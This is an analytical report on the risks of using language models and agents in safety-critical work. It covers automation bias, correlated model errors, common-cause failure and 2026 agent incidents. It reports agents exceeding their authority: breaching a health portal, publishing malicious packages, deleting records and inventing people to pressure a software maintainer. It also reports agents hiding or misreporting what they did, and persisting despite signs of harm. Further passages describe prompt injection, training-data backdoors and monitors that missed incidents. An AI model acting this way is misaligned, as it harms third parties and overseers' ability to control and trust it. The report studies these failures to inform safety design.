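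Aircraft have fewer defences against collision on the ground than in the air. Collision avoidance equipment stops giving climb and descend orders close to the runway, and pilots may have only seconds to see an obstacle. At Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024, a coastguard crew apparently took a message about their place in the queue as permission to enter the runway, and an airliner landed on their aircraft. All 379 people on the airliner escaped, but five of the six coastguard crew died. If both aircraft had been full airliners and the fire had spread faster, the death toll could have been similar to Tenerife's.

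### How large could a transport disaster be?

The number of people on board usually limits the deaths in a transport accident, but this limit does not hold when the cargo is dangerous or many vehicles share a flaw.

| Type of disaster | Historical example | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Two airliners collide | Tenerife, 1977 | 583 |
| A crowded ferry hits an oil tanker | Doña Paz, Philippines, 1987 | More than 4,000 |
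| A train releases toxic gas | Graniteville, South Carolina, 2005 | 9 |
| A ship's cargo explodes in port | Halifax, Canada, 1917 | Nearly 1,800 |
| A fleet shares a design flaw | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 |

Toxic cargo could do more harm than the Graniteville figure suggests. That crash released about 60 tons of chlorine in a small town at half past two in the morning, and about 5,400 people had to leave their homes. In the early 2000s, a scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory estimated that, in the worst case, a ruptured chlorine tank near a large crowd in Washington could kill or seriously harm 100,000 people within half an hour. No railway accident has come close to that. The invented brake rule could cause hundreds or thousands of deaths only if a full chlorine tank broke open in a crowded place, with the wind blowing towards the crowd and no time to evacuate.

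The danger from a shared flaw depends on how soon people recognise it. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the fleet, which probably prevented most of the other crashes the FAA had estimated.

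A flaw that takes effect everywhere at once gives no such warning. Suppose a software update makes the brakes fail on a particular date in a million automated cars, and 100,000 of them are on the road that morning. If one in 100 of those has a fatal crash before its owner can stop it, about 1,000 people would die before anyone could issue a recall, though the harm would end when the cars stopped. Releasing updates to a few thousand cars first would catch many faults, but not one that depends on a future date.

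### The safety case for automation

About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, many of them because a driver was drunk, tired, distracted or going too fast. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had on the same roads. In 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen, Germany, followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision avoidance system's correct instruction to climb. The airliner hit a cargo jet, killing 71 people.

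These are strong arguments for specialised systems that engineers have tested on one task, but they do not apply to a general language model that listens to the radio, which has no such safety record. A language model could help more safely with reading. In 2017 an Air Canada crew nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four airliners were waiting. One of the two parallel runways had closed for the night, and the notice about it was on page 8 of a 27-page briefing. A model that put this notice first might have helped, as long as the pilots could still see the full list.

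Faster rule-writing could save lives too. If a new rule would prevent 12 deaths a year, issuing it six months earlier would save about six people. But drafting is only part of the delay. The FAA gave the public about 30 to 60 days to comment on most of its recent proposals, and Skerry argues that the main obstacle to finishing rules is corporate and political opposition. Drafting a rule in 20 minutes would not shorten the comment period or reduce that opposition. The department could save some time at less risk if its experts decided what a rule must require and then had the model search accident reports for conditions they had forgotten.

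## Would human or automated checks catch the error?

In most of the scenarios above, a careful reader could have prevented the disaster. The biosafety officer could have turned to page nine, and an engineer could have asked what might flood both generators. The US Departments of Energy and Transportation count on such readers to check what language models write. Late checks sometimes work, as when officials caught the false report about the Chinese ship just before the boarding. How much protection checks give depends on how often reviewers find errors and whether successive checks would miss the same ones.

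### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, uses a definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which this bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as the invented reactor crew did when it cut back the emergency pumps. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it, as the biosafety officer did after reading only the model's summary.

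Researchers were studying whether people catch mach/ine errors long before language models existed. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) searched 13,821 papers and found 74 that met its criteria. Most of the research showed that decision aids improved people's performance overall but also introduced new errors. Workload, task complexity and time pressure influenced how much people over-relied on the aids. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong reading of a heart tracing in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the cases ended in unnecessary treatment.

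Experiments with language models have found similar effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. No group worked without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may have arisen because the first group lacked correct advice on three cases, not because they believed the errors.

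Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by having each doctor answer alone first. The 46 dermatology doctors then saw an answer and its citations from a language model with a search tool, and could change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. On 48 occasions, a doctor who had been right saw a wrong answer from the model, and on 17 of these the doctor gave up the right answer.

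Doctors abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, but they matter for tools such as Gordian and NIVA, whose developers offer citations as a safeguard. In the Farley test, a reviewer who opened the table the model cited would have noticed that the pressure was not in it, but one who only saw the citation might have felt reassured.

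The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were harder to mislead. They judged whether the tumour content of tissue samples was above a threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. The rate looks low partly because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, though it seemed to make their mistakes larger.

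All of these participants were medical staff working on short cases. An engineer reviewing a safety analysis may have days to think, which should help. But the engineer will also encounter errors far less often than the doctors in Pakistan, who saw them in half of their cases.

Adding a second person may not solve the problem. *Check the box!* describes a flight simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. Participants did better when the researchers told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. But the planted errors still misled some of the doctors in Pakistan, who had received similar teaching.

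### Why a full review is so hard

Rare errors are easier to miss than common ones. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

If reviewers of safety documents behaved in the same way, they would catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. Suppose a poor model makes a serious error in 500 of 1,000 documents and the reviewers miss 7% of these errors, so 35 get through. A much better model makes 10 errors and the reviewers miss 30% of them, so three get through. The better model is clearly safer, but the reviewers now catch 70% of the errors instead of 93%. A manager who measured their performance with the first model would overestimate how much they contribute with the second.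 Clinicians show a related pattern. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, they are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

Errors are harder to find in fluent text. An engineer's draft often shows where its writer was unsure, through a clumsy sentence, a blank or a question in the margin, and an experienced reviewer checks those places first. A language model can write a guess as smoothly as a fact, so its draft may lack these signs.

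Some claims are quick to check. With the source open, a reviewer can confirm a design pressure in a minute, and a program can quickly verify a formal mathematical proof, even one that took a long time to find. But to check that a list of routes by which water could reach the generators is complete, someone has to search the plant for others, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A reviewer who reads the model's list first may also find it harder to think of routes it missed.

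Spot checks take less work but often miss isolated errors. If one of the 2,000 statements in a document is dangerously wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 5% chance of picking it.

There is little evidence on how long a proper review takes, and the NASA review found no evidence on the full cost of safety arguments. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors who used GPT-4 to decide how to manage patients scored higher than those without it but took longer.

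### Loss of skill

Reviewers also have to remain able to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

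Something other than lost skill may explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The patients in the two periods also differed, and statistical adjustment may not have removed all the effects of those differences.

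A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but showed no clear lasting gain or loss.

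The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors still had the software on other days, so they may have kept their skill but paid less attention when working without it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not show how large such effects are or how long they last.

The effect in other fields is even less clear. The doctors in both studies still did every examination themselves, and the software only marked areas on the screen. An engineer who approves a model's calculations may go for years without doing one, which seems likely to cause a greater loss of skill. Reactor crews have some protection because they regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but people who review safety documents have no comparable training.

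The supply of new reviewers can fail even if no one's skills decline. An office might have 20 senior reviewers, two of whom retire each year. Juniors spend eight years drafting documents before they qualify, and two qualify each year. The office then gives the drafting to a language model and stops hiring juniors. For eight years nothing seems wrong, because the juniors already hired keep qualifying. After that the office loses two reviewers a year. If managers notice in year ten, when 16 are left, and start hiring juniors again at once, the first new reviewers will qualify in year 18, just as the last of the old ones retire.

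### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second language model can check every page at little cost and without tiring. The Department of Energy's planned "reviewing agent" would do this kind of check. A second model helps only if it recognises the first model's errors, and models often make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but a second accurate model checking its work may be less likely to notice those that remain.

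Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, since one tempting wrong option can attract them all. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, also found shared failures on open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 models tested, from 21 developers, failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.3%, so testing models two at a time can make a large panel look safer than it is. Seventeen problems is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of them.

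Adding more models brings little extra information when their errors overlap. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. This comparison may overstate the humans' advantage, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, and some of the models' "errors" may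 have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

Choosing a checker from another developer is a common remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may achieve little. Suppose that two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. The chance that both accept the same false claim is:

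p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. Using readings of models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If the checkers' errors were correlated to the same degree, both would accept 4.2% of false claims if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different families. Using different families therefore reduces the risk, but most of the increase over 1% remains.

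In the actual tests, which used 15 open models and simple factual claims, pairing models from different families helped even less. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Differences in accuracy between individual models mattered more than their family.

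A simple check exposes some shared errors. An engineer can ask both models whether a claim is true and, separately, whether its opposite is true. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error, and the engineer can tell without knowing the right answer. The check misses the error if both models answer yes to a false claim and no to its opposite.

Choosing checkers that differ in how they produce text may reduce errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated this difference among 38 models by measuring how poorly their answers compress together. Groups of five models that differed by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. This gain is useful, but small compared with the gain if the models' errors were independent.

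None of these experiments used reactor documents, biosafety reviews or transport rules. Many of the models were also weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Newer models will make fewer errors on these tests, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect those errors to be more varied.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers had to deal with shared failures long before language models, because duplicate pumps and valves often fail together. Their usual tool is the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits to Fleming. It divides the failures of each component into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that disable the whole group at once, and the rest strike components separately. Applied to three checks that each miss a fraction q of errors, the model gives:

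fraction that all three miss = ((1 − β) × q)³ + β × q

The first term covers separate misses that happen to coincide, and the second covers misses with a shared cause. The NRC's handbook on risk assessment gives a more detailed formula that also allows for causes affecting only two of the three components.

In the illustration below, each check misses 10% of errors. The values of β are assumptions, not measurements.

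| Share of each check's misses with a common cause (β) | Errors that pass three checks | Errors that pass four checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

If a fifth of the misses have a common cause, about 2% of errors pass all three checks, 20 times as many as if the checks were independent. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would barely change that share, but halving the shared misses would cut it nearly in half.

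For well-designed duplicate equipment, β is typically between 1% and 10%, and it is higher when components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. No one has measured it for checks on safety documents. As a rough comparison, an average judge on Kohli's panel was wrong on about 32% of the questions, and all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1%, so about 16% of an average judge's errors were shared by the whole panel.

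*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of nuclear control systems, explains that a common-cause failure needs both a cause and a way for that cause to reach several components. In a document review, the cause might be a wrong figure in an old report. If the drafting model, the reviewing model and the engineer who signs the document all rely on that report, the error reaches every check, and replacing one model with another would not help.

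Checks that look different can still share a weakness. Nuclear plants often have some emergency pumps with electric motors and others with steam turbines, so that a power cut can't stop them all. In 1998 both kinds failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee because of problems with the packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. The NRC warns in its handbook that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. The same warning could apply to language models, because two companies may have trained their models on much the same text.

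### When people and machines do better together

The strongest evidence for combining people and machines comes from medical screening. A Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading breast scans. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software rated the scans for risk, and most were then read by only one radiologist. The radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with the software, which suggests that it did not cause radiologists to miss more dangerous ones.

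That software does one narrow task and is not a language model. Hospitals also learn fairly soon whether a woman they declared healthy has cancer, so they can find out how well the method works. But a reactor's designers may wait decades for an event that tests their safety case.

The trial did not test the software alone, so it cannot show that the combination was better than either by itself. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task. Recognising laboratory hazards may be such a task, since trained people far outscored GPT-5.2 on LABSHIELD. Once a model is better than its reviewers, they may introduce more errors than they correct. In a trial that Sánchez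 describes, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without.

Better average performance without a human reviewer is not enough reason to remove the reviewer from a nuclear plant, where one rare error can outweigh thousands of small improvements. But it does mean that adding a person doesn't automatically make the plant safer, and that it matters how the person and the model work together.

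*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a promising check on a model's advice. Seventy-two doctors diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a coloured light showing how three models from other families rated each piece of advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. However, the researchers had invented the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. The light would be less useful against errors that all the models make.

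Airport scanners insert images of fictional weapons among the real bags so that screeners see threats often enough to stay alert. Supervisors can also measure how many of these images screeners miss. A licensing office could add deliberate errors to its drafts for the same purposes, but it would have to remove all of them before the nuclear plant was built.

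## Could a model cause harm by exceeding its authority or by being attacked?

An agent may act before anyone has checked what it is doing, whereas reviewers can correct a document before anyone relies on it. An agent may also do something nobody asked for. In 2026, several agents broke into real computer systems during tests, and researchers are still working out why.

### Three possible causes of one accident

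In this invented scenario, a railway uses an agent to reroute trains around delays. A repair crew has closed a section of track, and its signals stay red while the maintenance database lists the repair as unfinished. One night the agent marks the repair as finished in the database. The signals turn green and a train hits the crew.

The agent may have exceeded its authority in order to finish its task. It had instructions to clear a delay, and the closed track was preventing that.

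The agent might also have a goal that its owners did not intend. If its developers had rewarded it in training whenever trains kept moving, it might have learned to keep them moving regardless of the consequences. It would then open closed track even on nights with no delay to clear.

An outsider may also have manipulated the agent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes the main methods. In prompt injection, an attacker gets a system to treat the attacker's text as instructions. The text can be in an email, web page or manual that the agent reads for its work. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the data or feedback the model learns from. This can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger.

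Investigators could rerun the agent on that night's records, changing one thing at a time. If it leaves the track closed when the delay is removed, it probably overreached. If deleting one email stops it from opening the track, the email probably contained an injected instruction. If it opens closed track whatever its task, even when doing so hinders that task, it may have an unintended aim or a backdoor. To tell an unintended aim from a backdoor, investigators would have to search for a trigger or for tampered training data.

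Investigators of a harmful action by an agent would need to rerun the scenario many times, because the same agent can behave differently each time. They should also give little weight to the agent's own explanation, which may not match what caused the action.

### What agents did in 2026

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events partly from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

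OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept its access. The known harm was small, but OpenAI responded slowly. It had identified the breach by 12 August, in a review of billions of past runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was extremely concerned. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of it.

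In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described smaller cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

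A more alarming case occurred in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, which had to find protected data in a simulated network. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

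Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs of 43 with Mythos 5 (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of 35 runs (3%). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use.

Other tests did cause harm. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

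### Bad aims or too much persistence?

Developers mostly attribute these incidents to agents trying too hard to finish their tasks. After OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to their test, according to Paubox, an email security company. AISI likewise concluded that its agents had acted to complete the exercise. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

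Other evidence is harder to explain by persistence alone. Some of AISI's agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. When people publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent with a hidden aim might do the same, but hiding what it had done would also help an agent that was only trying to finish the exercise.

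In July, Anthropic said that its first three incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

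Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Its earlier *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave much the same diagnosis, but also blamed failures in Anthropic's own security. Anthropic found no model that pursued a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight in any of its four incidents. Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often in reruns that included hints that the attack was unauthorised, which suggests that it had partly misunderstood its permissions.

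Overreach is the best explanation on this evidence, since every known action served the task. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that dismisses signs of harm whenever they would require it to stop has a serious fault, even without a secret plan. The dispute is also partly about terminology. Anthropic calls this behaviour "misaligned", while others reserve that term for agents with aims of their own. Anthropic is judging its own product, so an independent review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, should carry more weight.

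### Recognising a danger and avoiding it

A language model may identify an action as dangerous when asked, yet still take it when working as an agent. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three ways, using 328 risky situations with simulated tools. In the first test, models judged whether a briefly described action was risky, such as an agent deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered. All the models identified more than 98% of the risks. When they read a detailed record of the agent's actions instead, they identified 60% to 88%. In the third test, the model took over from the agent just before the dangerous step and acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases, depending on the model.

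The design exaggerates the gap. The right answer in the first test was always "yes", so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. Tang and colleagues also chose situations in which earlier agents had behaved dangerously, so the last test does not show how often agents would do so in normal work. The results do show that asking a model about hazards is a poor way to decide whether it should operate a plant, because its answers reveal little about what it would do at the controls.

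Adding safety guidance to the instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 18% to 55%. The rate was 80% when a second copy of the model criticised each proposed action before the agent took it. Across eight models, this second method raised the average pass rate from 14% to 69%, so nearly a third of the cases still failed.

Those models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the more capable ones were no better at acting safely on what they recognised. Newer models have improved on at least one related test. When Anthropic recreated the malicious package incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour in a real system could be better or worse.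 Even a 30% rate would be far too high for an operator. If an agent met ten such situations, each with an independent 30% risk, it would have a 97% chance of taking at least one harmful action.

### Failures in ordinary programming

Complaints from programmers may be a better guide to everyday overreach than hacking exercises, which are unusual work. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures that occurred without any attacker. They rated 326 of these (60%) as high or critical in severity.

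In 40% of the incidents, the agent broke an explicit instruction or limit. About a quarter involved destructive commands, such as deleting working code, and 18% involved getting past an access control. One developer told an agent to add code without changing existing code. The agent changed a settings file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then falsely reported that it had undone the change. Al Hasan and Biswas found such false claims in 86 incidents and call them "deception", without assuming the agent intended to deceive.

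Failures were more severe when the task required power to change a system. About 65% of failures in bug fixing and 68% in setup work were of high or critical severity, compared with fewer than half in documentation. The difference is moderate, and the data are seriously limited because programmers report failures, especially bad ones, but rarely report tasks that went well. The study therefore cannot show how often agents fail at each kind of task, but it does support the narrower conclusion that mistakes do more damage when an agent can change a system.

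Better models would not prevent all of these failures. Al Hasan and Biswas examined a small sample of 15 incidents and traced nine to the model and six to the software that connected it to its tools. A railway could make the same kind of mistake by giving its agent permission to edit the maintenance database when the agent only needs to read it.

### Attacks through documents and training data

An agent's authority also determines what an attacker can gain by manipulating it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless to an isolated chatbot and dangerous to an agent that can change a database. Suppose a supplier's manual contains a hidden line telling AI tools to record a valve inspection as complete. A model that only summarises the manual might produce an odd summary, but an agent that keeps the maintenance records might cancel the inspection.

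The attacker could itself be an AI agent. In AISI's test, one agent tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. Another left public messages that later agents found and used. An agent that exceeds its authority in one organisation could therefore manipulate a model in another, and investigators at the second might find an injected instruction that no human wrote.

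An attacker can poison a model during training by planting documents that create a backdoor. If the backdoor responds only to a rare phrase, a laboratory could test the model for months without seeing anything wrong. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a simple backdoor, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so it is unclear whether so few documents could teach a model to approve an unsafe experiment.

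### From computer networks to physical systems

None of the 2026 incidents involved a reactor, a laboratory robot or a traffic system. Some of the conditions that contributed to them would probably be present in those settings, but not all.

| Condition | In the 2026 incidents | In an operator role |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to attack | Present in the hacking exercises, absent in the Medicare case | Absent |
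| Safeguards against hacking | Switched off or weaker than in public products | Probably on, but not designed to recognise a dangerous valve command |
| Internet access | Open, sometimes by mistake | Usually blocked in a reactor control room, more likely in a laboratory that orders supplies online |
| A task with no permitted solution | Present in some runs | Likely when equipment fails or a delay cannot be cleared |
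| Time for people to step in | Often hours or days | Sometimes only seconds |

Anthropic thinks the worst behaviour in its incidents is unlikely unless someone has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, and it is the best reason not to apply the 21% or 80% figures to a power plant. But the Medicare agent was only researching health spending, and the programmers in Al Hasan and Biswas' study had asked for routine work. A model can therefore exceed its authority without being told to attack anything, although the most elaborate cases may require such an instruction.

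Developers would have to train and test a reactor agent mostly in simulators, since nobody can rehearse accidents on a real reactor. Human operators also train in simulators, but they know from their location whether they are in one. An agent with Mythos 5's biased reasoning might treat a real alarm as another exercise.

The barriers that worked in AISI's test were mostly people. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow. Its security team contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, and no system monitored the exercise as it ran.

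A monitor can also fail by relying on the explanation of the model it is checking. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its own incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the agents' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor in a plant would be safer if it judged the agent's commands against instrument readings and ignored the agent's explanation.

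A reactor has stronger barriers than a software project, including a protection system separate from the everyday controls. But attackers can still reach such systems. In 2017, human hackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, which led staff to discover the intrusion.

The railway in the invented scenario has a weaker barrier, because its signals depend on a database entry that the agent can change. If the crew had needed to turn a trackside key before the signals could go green, the false entry would have had no effect. The key would work equally well whether the agent was overreaching, pursuing its own aim or following an attacker's instructions.

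### Why the cause matters in an operator role

If overreach is the only problem, the railway can predict that it is most likely when the agent cannot finish its task by permitted means. The railway could test the agent on delays that no safe route can clear, and give it an approved way to stop and call a dispatcher. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task, which suggests why an approved way to stop matters. At a plant, the usual means stop working in an emergency, so an operator agent would be most likely to overreach when doing so would cause the most harm.

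An unintended aim would make tests much less informative, because an agent might behave well whenever a situation looked like a test. It would also undermine the usual way of calculating risk. If two independent barriers are each out of service 1% of the time, both are out at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. An agent that fails at random is unlikely to do so during those minutes, but an agent with a harmful aim, or a human attacker controlling an agent, could wait for them.

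No published incident shows an agent waiting for several failures to coincide before causing harm. If one did, harm would be most likely during the rare coincidences that engineers can normally discount, and a second copy of the same agent might have no reason to raise the alarm.

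## Which failure pathways do analysts think matter most, and what would block them?

A failure pathway is a chain of causes through which deploying a model could lead to disaster. Analysts disagree about which pathways matter most, partly because they study different things. Nuclear safety engineers write about licensing, AI developers test whether their models could help someone build a weapon, and regulators ask whether their rules are still adequate.

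### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They answered in three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew well, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

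If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and a 21% chance from weapons and cyberattacks. Both estimates fell to 12% with cost-effective precautions. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked twentieth by severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

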